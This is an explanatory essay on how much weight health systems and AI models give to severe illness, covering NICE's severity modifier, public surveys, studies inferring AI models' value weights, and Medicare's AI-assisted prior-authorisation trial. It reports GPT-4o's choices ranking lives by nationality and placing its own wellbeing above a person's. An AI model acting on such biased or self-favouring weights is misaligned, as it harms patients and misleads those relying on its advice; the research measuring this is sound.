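Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024) tested the modifier against public opinion in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*. The ABPI commissioned and funded the study, and the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation in London, carried it out. A journal published it in June 2026. The results come from 990 people who answered all the main questions.

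In one task, people said what share of future health a 40-year-old would have to lose before they would call the condition severe. The average answer was 48% for "severe" and 64% for "very severe". NICE's proportional cut-offs are 85% and 95%.

The other task was a person trade-off between two groups of 100 patients, all aged 45. Without their illness, each patient could expect 30 more years of full health. One group would lose 20% of this and the other between 30% and 95%. Treatment would give patients in either group the equivalent of two healthy years, but the health service could treat only one group. After the respondent chose a group, the survey enlarged the other one until the respondent had no preference or it reached 1,000 patients.

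| Future health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's weight, by proportional shortfall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

The means are higher because a minority gave extreme answers, so Hayes and colleagues rely on the medians. These rise until patients have lost 65% of their future health, then level off and dip at 95%. The researchers suggest that the dip may reflect doubts about whether two more healthy years would do much for people who have lost almost all their future health. They conclude that public concern begins at much lower shortfalls than NICE's rule recognises.

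NICE is less strict than the last column suggests. If a 45-year-old can expect about 17 discounted QALYs, which fits the figures used earlier, losing 75% of them gives an absolute shortfall of nearly 13, which is already enough for a weight of 1.2.

A more serious problem is that the survey compares every group with patients who lose only 20% of their future health. Few patients in NICE's appraisals lose so little, and the average loss is 64%. In the survey, patients who lose 85% get about the same weight as those who lose 65%, and those who lose 95% get slightly less. So the results support favouring moderately and very ill patients over mildly ill ones, but they offer almost no support for singling out the very worst off, as NICE's rule does. And if NICE gave a weight of 1.75 to everyone who loses at least 65%, many of the patients whose care its decisions displaced would deserve the same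 weight.

The study has other limits too:

- It described only patients in their forties, and people might give different weights to children or 80-year-olds.
- Its losses were undiscounted, so its absolute cut-offs aren't comparable with NICE's.
- About 61% of respondents had a higher education, compared with 34% of the population, and only 3% were 75 or older.
- Everyone answered the most severe comparison first. In trials that started with the mildest, many people hit the maximum at fairly moderate levels of severity.

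The last point shows how much the numbers depend on the design. People who repeated their first answer would also produce a flat line at the severe end, although the separate question about cut-offs pointed to a similar level, about 65%.

The ABPI's members would earn more if NICE lowered its cut-offs, so its funding of the study is a reason to want an independent repeat, but not to dismiss the results. The researchers started with the most severe patients and relied on medians, both of which made the weights smaller, and they published enough detail for others to check their reasoning.

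Not all studies find that people favour the severely ill. In OHE's *Understanding Social Preferences* (2012), most of the 60 people interviewed in south-east England thought that producing the most health mattered more than prioritising severe illness. A more recent Norwegian experiment, reported in ISPOR's *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off*, first measured how good or bad each participant thought various states of health were, so that "worse off" matched that person's own view. Participants slightly favoured the better-off group even when both groups would gain equally. But they were unusually well educated, and the experiment didn't test gains in length of life.

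### Wider concern, sparing use

Hayes's survey respondents seem to want a larger extra weight, while many people in NICE's 2025 dialogue wanted NICE to use it sparingly. The two groups were partly answering different questions. The dialogue participants had to consider drugs that do little, but the survey respondents didn't, because every treatment in the survey worked equally well.

About 60% of Hayes's respondents agreed that the NHS should be willing to spend more on patients with more severe conditions, but 65% agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible, regardless of who receives it. Someone can consistently think both that many conditions are severe and that few treatments justify taking care away from other patients.

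To cover more conditions without displacing more care, NICE would have to lower the weights. For example, spreading the old total of 45.5 over half of the 364 past decisions would give each of them a weight of 1.25. NICE has resisted covering more conditions because more than a third of its decisions already get extra weight, and it intends the modifier to be an exception. Neither Hayes's survey nor the dialogue asked people to choose between a small weight for many conditions and a large weight for a few.

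### The survey due in 2027

NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care have commissioned a larger study, whose main phase began in January 2026. NICE expects the final report by the end of 2027 (*Questions from the public*, 2026). NICE had announced no results by early December 2026.

EEPRU's *Theme 2* describes what appears to be the same project. EEPRU is a government-funded research unit on the economics of health and social care. The team includes Tsuchiya, Rowen and Wailoo, who worked on several of the earlier studies. The team plans to survey a representative sample of the public in England, estimate weights that NICE could apply directly to QALYs, and interview people about the reasons for their answers.

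After the 2025 dialogue, NICE recommended that the survey test whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values or whether others would fit better. It also wants to know how people's priorities change with the amount and type of health that patients lose and that treatment restores. The answer to this second question could explain much of the gap between Hayes's results and the dialogue's.

The survey is unlikely to produce a single exact weight. In earlier work for NICE, EEPRU recommended using several survey techniques and looking for broad agreement, because every technique has flaws. The survey also can't show which NHS patients lose care when NICE approves a drug, and NICE has called for separate research on that question.

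NICE plans no immediate changes to the modifier. Citeline reported that senior health economists publicly disagreed about NICE's methods at its 2025 conference. NICE has said that public values should guide any future change, rather than the priorities of groups with a financial interest in the outcome. It will also consider policy and practical constraints, so the weights may stay the same even if the survey supports different ones.

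## What weights do current AI models reveal?

NICE publishes its severity weights in its manual. Nobody has written such a table for GPT-4o, Claude or the other large language models that many people now ask for medical advice, so researchers have to infer a model's weights from its choices, much as they do with survey respondents. They have found that models choose between patients far more consistently than people do, and that models often disagree with people and with one another. The weights can also vary greatly with the wording of the question. No known study measures whether a model gives extra weight to people near death.

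### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues developed the best-known method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked a model which of two states of the world it would prefer and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to measure how often the model chose each one.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a score for how good the model's choices imply it is. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

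P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ uses the standard bell curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If both variances are 1 and the averages differ by 2.3, it picks the one with the higher average about 95% of the time.

The last step links utility to the number of people saved. For N people from group X, the researchers fitted the curve

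U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

The slope a measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, and b measures how much it favours the group. If two groups have the same slope, saving one person from X is worth as much as saving exp((b_X − b_Y) / a) people from Y. This exchange rate is a value weight for whole lives. For example, if a is 1 and the two values of b differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is about 10.

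These rates are sensitive to the slope because calculating them involves dividing by it. If the slope were 0.5, the same gap would give a rate of about 100. So a model whose choices depend little on numbers can have an extreme exchange rate even if it only mildly favours one group.

Under this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. American lives also ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani ones. In a second test, which measured wellbeing in QALYs, GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such results aren't random noise. They tested 23 models on 500 varied outcomes, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

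### How much of the ten-to-one rate comes from the question?

The question did not specify that the people in the rejected option would die as a result, so a model could interpret it as a question about which of two pieces of news is better rather than whom to save. One critic reran part of the experiment with the published code and stated who would live and die under each option. The table shows the value of one life from each country relative to one Japanese life.

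| Country | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |

When the wording changed, the countries stayed in the same order, but the rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The paper's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities needn't match. He also said that letting the model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to 1. That is a fair defence of the claim that models have orderly preferences. But anyone who rations health care needs the rate as well as the order, and the rate depended on the wording.

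Forcing a choice is another problem, because a model with no preference still has to pick a side. When other researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued the lives equally. Similarly, in the 2019 survey for NICE, fewer people favoured the dying patient when they could answer "no preference". But a model may give a neutral answer because it is a safe thing to say, and that answer doesn't show how the model would rank two patients if it had to.

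Models can also favour an option because it is listed first or second. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always picks the same position produces a tie, which they treat as indifference between the outcomes. Averaging works less well if the position bias is stronger for some pairs than for others.

There is some evidence on newer models, but no study has cleanly repeated the ten-to-one result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. One set of outcomes was the number of lives saved in different countries, and the fitted rankings predicted 93% of the choices held back for testing. So these models rank lives by nationality consistently when they have to choose, but they may not share GPT-4o's ranking or exchange rates.

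The two researchers then tested whether the rankings affect the quality of a model's work. They told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. This is good evidence that models don't treat their rankings as goals. But the rankings could still affect decisions in health care, where somebody may ask a model for its ranking and follow it.

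The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, applied a similar method to lives in various categories, which raises the same doubts about wording. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it ranks countries by how much a model trusts them and would welcome their growing influence, which may not match how highly the model values their citizens' lives.

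### Fifty dilemmas for models and doctors

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used cases much closer to ordinary medicine than trading lives between countries. In each of the 50 cases, a doctor could reasonably recommend either of two options, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or letting the patient go. A language model drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of the remaining 50.

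In each case, at least two of four principles of medical ethics conflict: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Twelve models, in the role of an experienced physician, answered every case ten times. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered every case once.

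To infer weights, the researchers scored each recommendation +1 if it promotes a principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Write Δ for the first recommendation's score on a principle minus the second's, and p for the probability of choosing the first. Logistic regression then finds the four weights that best fit the choices across all 50 cases:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

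Suppose that holding the psychiatric patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice, while letting the patient go is neutral on all four. With invented weights of 1 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence, 0.3 for nonmaleficence and 0.2 for justice, the right-hand side is −1 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.4. A decision-maker with these weights would hold the patient about 40% of the time.

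Chandak and colleagues convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula that magnifies the differences between them. In the invented example, autonomy has twice the weight of beneficence, but its share is 79% and beneficence's is 12%. The shares are useful for comparing decision-makers, but nobody could multiply a health gain by them, as NICE does with its value weights.

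The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation was chosen by more than 70% of them, and the disagreement in the median case was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The models' answers were also no less consistent in cases where physicians were more divided, as the correlation between model inconsistency and physician disagreement averaged −0.005.

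When the models were no longer told to choose, about 99% of their answers still recommended one option, so the instruction alone does not explain their consistency. The written explanations usually discussed principles on both sides and then reached the same conclusion as before. A patient who reads one of these answers sees a balanced discussion and cannot tell that the model would reach the same conclusion almost every time.

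These choices also changed less under rewording than the exchange rates did. In tests on three models, paraphrasing the case changed fewer than 9% of answers, compared with 3% when researchers repeated the same question. Reversing the case's ethical content changed 23%, so the models clearly responded to what matters, but about three-quarters of their answers stayed the same.

### Most models fell within the physicians' range

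Eight of the 12 models had priorities whose distance from the physician panel's overall priorities fell within the range covering 95% of individual physicians. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were closest to the panel. The other four models, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

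Each physician answered each case only once, so some of the spread between physicians is chance, which makes it easier for a model to fall within their range. The panel was also a convenience sample, mainly from academic medical centres, so it can't show what doctors in general think.

The scores that link recommendations to principles are also in doubt. When other physicians scored the cases again without seeing the original scores, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new scores, mostly the same models were closest to the panel and furthest from it, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from these doctors than of exactly how it ranks the four principles.

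### One weight for a million patients

A model's advice may do harm even if its priorities resemble those of some real doctor. That doctor sees only a few thousand patients, and most other patients see someone else, whereas a widely used model could apply the same priorities to many more people.

Suppose 1,000 patients face the same decision, and 72% of doctors would recommend palliative care while 28% would recommend more treatment. If each patient sees a random doctor, about 280 will be advised to have more treatment, whereas none will be if they all consult one model that gives the majority recommendation.

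Variation between doctors can make advice match patients' values less often. If patients' values also split 72 to 28, a randomly chosen doctor's advice matches the patient's values about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), compared with 72% for the model. But the model's advice is wrong for the same 28% of patients every time, those who want treatment. If they see two doctors, there is a 48% chance that at least one will recommend it, whereas asking the same model again will almost always produce the same answer. A model could avoid this problem by adapting its advice to what each patient says they want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests this with four models.

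A model's mistakes can also affect more people. If the majority's view turned out to be wrong, the doctors would have misadvised 720 people, while the model would have misadvised all 1,000. If a developer's update changes the model's value weights, everyone's advice changes on the same day, possibly without anyone noticing.

NICE also applies one set of weights to a whole country, so uniformity alone can't be the objection. But NICE publishes its weights and consults on them, and companies and patients can dispute them. The value weights in these models became visible only because researchers gave the models 50 dilemmas and ran a regression. Chandak and colleagues found that the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but patients benefit from that variety only if they consult more than one model.

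### Who gets the kidney?

None of those 50 cases involves deciding how much of one patient's health is worth how much of another's. Kidney allocation comes closer, because giving a kidney to one patient means another goes without it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same choices people had faced in three earlier studies. The models are fairly old now and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini up to 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek V3 and R1.

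In the first set of choices, the two patients differed in age, drinking or the number of family members who depended on them. Like people, the models mostly gave the kidney to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices matched people's less closely on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. As in the clinical dilemmas, the models' answers varied little. About 17% of people's answers differed from the most common one, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models in that comparison.

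The second set shows how the models traded one feature against another. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age first, but they might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, which amounts to giving one feature unlimited weight.

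In the third set of cases, which had divided people, the models gave relatively more weight to how many years the transplant would add, while people cared more about how long each patient had waited. This puts the models closer to the health economist's starting point, which is to decide by the size of the gain. Community members who set weights for heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also gave life years gained the most weight, at 0.37 of the total.

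The researchers also gave the models the option of flipping a coin, which people chose regularly but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Further training on people's decisions helped to a limited extent. Dickerson and colleagues retrained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen3 14B, went from predicting 58% of the choices to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree (78%). The retrained models also learned how often people chose to flip a coin, but not in which cases, since more than 60% of the models' flips came where the person had made a choice.

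### Blame without consequences

Three members of that team later found models doing the opposite and leaving almost everything to chance. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in all. In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use that may have caused the illness.

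Models and people agreed that patients with such a habit are responsible for their behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But they disagreed about whether this should affect who gets the kidney. About 68% of people gave it to the patient without the habit, and most of the others wanted a random choice. Reasoning models gave it to that patient only 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%, and nearly all the model versions usually opted for a random choice. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9.

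Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 mini were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit. GPT-5.4 mini chose the other patient in about 20% of trials, whereas only 3.2% of people did.

Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the word "random" explained the contrast with the earlier kidney study. It didn't, because the models also randomised when the option was to flip a coin. Their explanation is that the two patients here differed only in the habit, which the scenario said had no medical effect on the transplant. In the earlier study, the patients also differed in age or dependants, which the models could use to choose between them.

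Choosing at random between two patients who would gain equally means giving both a value weight of 1. Most people gave the patient with the habit a weight below 1, though a choice between equal gains can't show how far below. The models aren't obviously wrong. Many ethicists would side with them, and Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the difference without endorsing either side. But a hospital that expected a model to reflect public opinion would get different choices, and it might not notice because the model agrees with the public about responsibility.

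A patient's ignorance of the risk also affected the models' answers more than people's. When the patient couldn't easily have known about the risk, the share of non-reasoning models' answers that favoured the other patient fell from 37.4% to 12.6%, while people's views hardly changed.

### Costly treatment for rare diseases

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of treatment. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, on 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases, and people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed them. Each case offers two defensible actions that serve different principles, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

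When one action served justice, the models chose it between 57% (Qwen3 14B) and 70% (DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. Every model chose justice at a higher rate than any other principle. The researchers also split justice into four kinds, and equal sharing of resources made up the largest part of the models' choices, well ahead of giving priority to the greatest need. They conclude that models may give too little weight to disease severity.

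That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The cases set justice against autonomy or beneficence, and didn't make the models choose directly between equal shares and need. The definition of equality is also unusual, because it concerns whether a therapy that costs, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model may refuse such a therapy because of its opportunity cost, which NICE's committees also consider, rather than to give everyone the same amount.

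The answers depended much more on who had to make the decision than on which model was used. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that respected autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. The effect on choices about justice is unknown, because a committee was deciding in nearly all of those cases. An official and a patient who describe the same treatment to the same model might therefore get different advice, each in line with what that person would expect to hear.

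### Life against money, and people near death

The closest thing to a threshold would be the price a model puts on a year of life. We found no test in which a model decides how much a health service should pay to extend a patient's life. The nearest one concerns a person's own life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They varied the age at death between 60 and 90 and the household income by up to a third in either direction.

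Comparing how strongly longevity and income affected choices shows how much income a longer life was worth. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, longevity had 1.84 times as much effect on its choices as on people's, and income 1.27 times as much. Relative to income, it therefore valued longevity about 45% more than people did (1.84 / 1.27), but this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, this figure rose to about 127%, and the difference was statistically significant.

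Reasoning thus made the model worse at matching people's trade-off between money and life, but slightly better at predicting which story they would choose. The order of the stories still affected this newer model's answers. When it answered directly, the order effect was about five times as large as in people and ran in the opposite direction.

The researchers wanted GPT-5.4 to answer as an American choosing a life would, so a good match means that it predicts people's choices well. A model can do that and still advise something different, so these figures don't show what GPT-5.4 would recommend to a health service.

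Prices for smaller harms suggest that such figures would vary widely. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov et al., 2025) asked six older models to accept or refuse money on a user's behalf in return for waiting, walking, hunger or pain. The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rewriting the question in the first person raised Gemini's price to €1.19 and lowered Claude's to €6.74. For a painful shock at half the level the user could tolerate, GPT-4o required about €149, four others required less than €5, and Mixtral refused every amount offered.

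The weight that NICE argued over for 13 years remains unmeasured in these systems. The kidney studies show that many models favour younger patients, but a young patient isn't necessarily a dying one. Researchers could measure the weight by giving a model many pairs of patients, one with a year to live and one with ten, and varying how much time treatment would add for each. Write p for the probability that the model treats the dying patient, and G_d and G_o for the gains to the dying patient and the other one. They would then fit

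ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(G_d / G_o)

The model is equally likely to choose either patient when the patient further from death gains exp(α / β) times as much, so that ratio is its value weight for nearness to death. If α were 0.8 and β were 2, the weight would be about 1.5.

The test would need the same safeguards as a good survey of people, and the question would have to make clear that the other patient goes without treatment. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for every new version of a model. A very small β would be a warning that the size of the gain hardly affected the model's choices. The weight could then be enormous for the same reason that a shallow slope inflates the exchange rate between countries.

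## Whose values should an AI system follow?

Measuring how much weight a model gives to people near death would not show whether that weight is right. At least six groups could claim a say in choosing the weight: the public, patients, clinicians, the insurer or health service, elected lawmakers and the model's developer. Which claim is strongest depends mainly on what the system is for and whose money it helps to spend.

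Suppose a cancer drug extends life from 12 months to 15, but its side effects lower quality of life from 0.8 to 0.7 for all 15 months, as scored by the public. The drug raises a patient's expected QALYs from 0.8 to 0.875, a gain of 0.075. At an extra cost of £3,000, that is £40,000 per QALY. One AI system might advise a patient considering the drug, another might review a claim for it for an insurer, and a third might help a public agency decide whether to fund it.

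### Six claims to set the weight

The public pays for the drug through taxes or premiums, and anyone may one day need it or the care it displaces, so people have reason to think about both sides of the trade. But most of them have never had advanced cancer and may be wrong about what it is like. A workshop can quickly teach them about opportunity cost, but it can't give them the experience of being ill. Some participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue assumed that dying patients would often prefer palliative care, and no dying patients were there to correct them.

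A patient who has been through chemotherapy knows what a life scored at 0.7 feels like, while a healthy survey respondent has to imagine it. But in a public system, a patient who needs this drug pays very little of the £3,000 and has a strong reason to want a high weight. The people who lose care when the NHS funds the drug are patients too, mostly with other illnesses, and they rarely find out. An agency that asks patients for their views can easily hear only from those who stand to gain. Cancer charities, for instance, helped to arrange the discussions behind the Richards review.

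Clinicians have watched many people go through the illness and know what the drug can do. But they aren't taught in their training how much three months is worth, and the physicians in the study by Chandak and colleagues often disagreed about the same case. A good doctor also acts for the patient in the consulting room, which makes it hard to be fair to strangers who need the same money, and some doctors are paid more if they give more treatment.

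The insurer or health service sees the whole budget and has to balance it, so it is better placed than any of the other groups to compare this drug with everything else the money could buy. But it also has an interest in refusing the drug. That objection is much stronger against a private insurer, which may keep some of the money it saves, than against the NHS, which has to spend the money on other patients.

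Lawmakers can make rules for everyone, and voters can remove them from office. But lawmakers tend to settle principles and leave the numbers to somebody else. Sweden's parliament ranked need above cost-effectiveness but did not say by how much, and the US Congress barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold but did not say how Medicare should compare treatments instead.

The developer's claim is mostly practical. Instructions never cover every case, so training fills the gaps, and the developer controls the training. The developer can also test a model before release and correct it afterwards. But nobody chose a software company to ration health care, and its choices may reach patients in dozens of countries with different laws. OpenAI seems to accept part of this objection. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it rejects a future in which a few people control AI and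 says it wants systems that more people can understand and help shape.

### Advising one patient

In the first role, the patient's own weights should decide, because she is the one who will live through the 12 or 15 months. The public's scores slightly favor the drug, but it is better for her only if she rates life on it above 0.64 (0.8 × 12 / 15). If she rates it at 0.6, she can expect 0.75 QALY with the drug and 0.8 without it, so the drug makes her worse off by her own standards. Another patient, whose first grandchild is due in 13 months, might reasonably take the drug even if she rates life on it at 0.5.

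The assistant should consider cost in this advice if she has to pay some of it herself. If a public service has already agreed to fund the drug, the assistant should not ration it a second time by playing down its benefits. She would then be subject to a worse version of the agency's decision, and she couldn't appeal it.

A good adviser who follows her weights would still check the first thing she says. She may think the drug is a cure, or say that she doesn't want to be a burden when she would actually like more time. But an assistant that keeps questioning a clear preference is substituting its own.

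*The Value Sensitivity Gap*, by the physician Sanjay Basu, tested how far models adjust their advice to such preferences. The two cases came from the notes of community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators who look after patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy for cancer, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added a statement from the patient to each case, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. Other statements concerned cost, risk, the burden of treatment, natural remedies and who should make the decision. Each model then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

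| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

The four models had quite different default values, so a patient who doesn't state her own gets advice that depends on which model she uses. Whenever a patient stated a preference, all four models acknowledged her values, even when the recommendation barely changed. Acknowledgment is therefore poor evidence that a patient's values affected the recommendation.

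Statements about quality and length of life moved the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, one of the largest effects in the study. The effect was clearer for patients who wanted to live longer. Basu also lists the preference for quality of life as statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.002 is above the study's corrected cut-off of about 0.001. This weaker result may partly reflect the scale, because a model that starts at 2 can rise by three points but fall by only one.

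Worry about cost had no significant effect. The models may not have responded to it, or two cases may have been too few to detect a response. The study is in effect a trial of the method, since it used one run per case and relied on the models' own ratings. It is also hard to say how large a shift would have been right, because a patient on a cheap and gentle treatment can worry about money and side effects without needing different advice.

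Basu tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to do better. When the prompt asked it to list the patient's values before reasoning, the average shift fell slightly. Asking it to score each treatment option on several criteria, or to disclose its own leanings, raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5% in the one case tested, but that increase could easily be chance.

### Advising a public agency

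The agency's analyst faces a different question, because approval would commit other people's money for every eligible patient. Suppose the typical patient is 65 and would expect 11 more QALYs without the disease, but only 0.8 with it. The proportional shortfall is then 0.93, which has a weight of 1.2 under NICE's current rule.

| Weight in the analyst's tool | Weighted cost per QALY | Against NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000 |
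|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra weight) | £40,000 | Above it |
| 1.2 (current rule) | £33,300 | Near the top |
| 1.7 (the old end-of-life limit) | £23,500 | Below it |

Whether the drug looks like poor value or a bargain depends only on the weight. If each patient's own weights counted, everyone with this cancer could push the figure up, and the people who lose care would have no say. A model's own weight would be no better, since nobody agreed to it and it might change with the next update. If the agency sets the weight in public, companies, patients and taxpayers can all find it and argue against it.

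Public weights can still be bad. NICE's weight of 1.7 grew out of the prices drug companies charged, and the agency kept the total amount of extra weight when it dropped the rule. An analyst who thinks the official weight is wrong can write a memo saying so. An AI system should do the same kind of thing by applying the official weight, showing how the result changes under other weights, and pointing out weak evidence. If the system quietly used a weight it considered fairer, the agency would be defending a decision it hadn't made.

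### Reviewing claims for an insurer

People disagree about whose values an insurer's tool should follow because it handles one patient at a time, like the assistant, but spends other people's money, like the agency.

If insurance policies were precise, the patient could rightly say that she has already paid for cover, so the only question is whether her policy includes the drug. The tool would then need no weight of its own to judge whether three more months are worth the price. But many policies promise "medically necessary" treatment, and somebody has to decide whether three extra months with bad side effects qualifies. The insurer can argue that a generous reading raises everyone's premiums, and the patient's doctor can argue that necessity is a medical judgement.

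Time can act as a weight too. If approval took eight weeks instead of two, our patient would wait six more weeks, almost half the time the drug could add.

The largest public test of this role is in the United States. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial of this requirement, known as prior authorisation, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, private technology companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The government encourages these companies to use AI.

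The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the trial's rules in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria and normally answer within three days. Software can approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and doctors and patients can appeal if Medicare then denies the claim. A doctor can also skip prior authorisation and treat the patient, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays. The trial excludes emergencies and any service where delay would put patients at substantial risk.

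Officially, then, the companies don't set any weights, but the way they are paid makes this harder to believe. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of the average cost of the service for each refusal that stands, with reductions for inaccurate or late decisions. It gets nothing if a doctor or patient later overturns the refusal, and it is paid only once per patient for each service. So it earns more when it prevents more spending, and the patient's health affects its income only through the reductions.

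The strength of the penalties depends on how often patients and doctors appeal. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, from the US health policy research group KFF, reports that they rarely do. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, 67% of appeals succeed. If one in ten refusals in the trial were appealed and 67% of those appeals succeeded, a company would lose its payment for fewer than seven refusals in every hundred. Resubmissions would cost it some more payments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the trial's records and reports that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a company, which is a more serious threat if it is willing to carry it out.

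### What happened in the Medicare trial

Use of the targeted services fell quickly. Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the trial states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Judging the trial requires knowing whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and the lead author, Hannah Neprash, says the researchers can't tell yet.

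The number of refusals doesn't settle it either. EFF found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer says in slides on the Ohio State Medical Association's website (2026) that it approves about 80% of cases. That would mean it refuses about 20%, still more than the 12% that KFF gives for standard requests in Medicare Advantage. But CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a careful reviewer would probably refuse more of them than of ordinary care.

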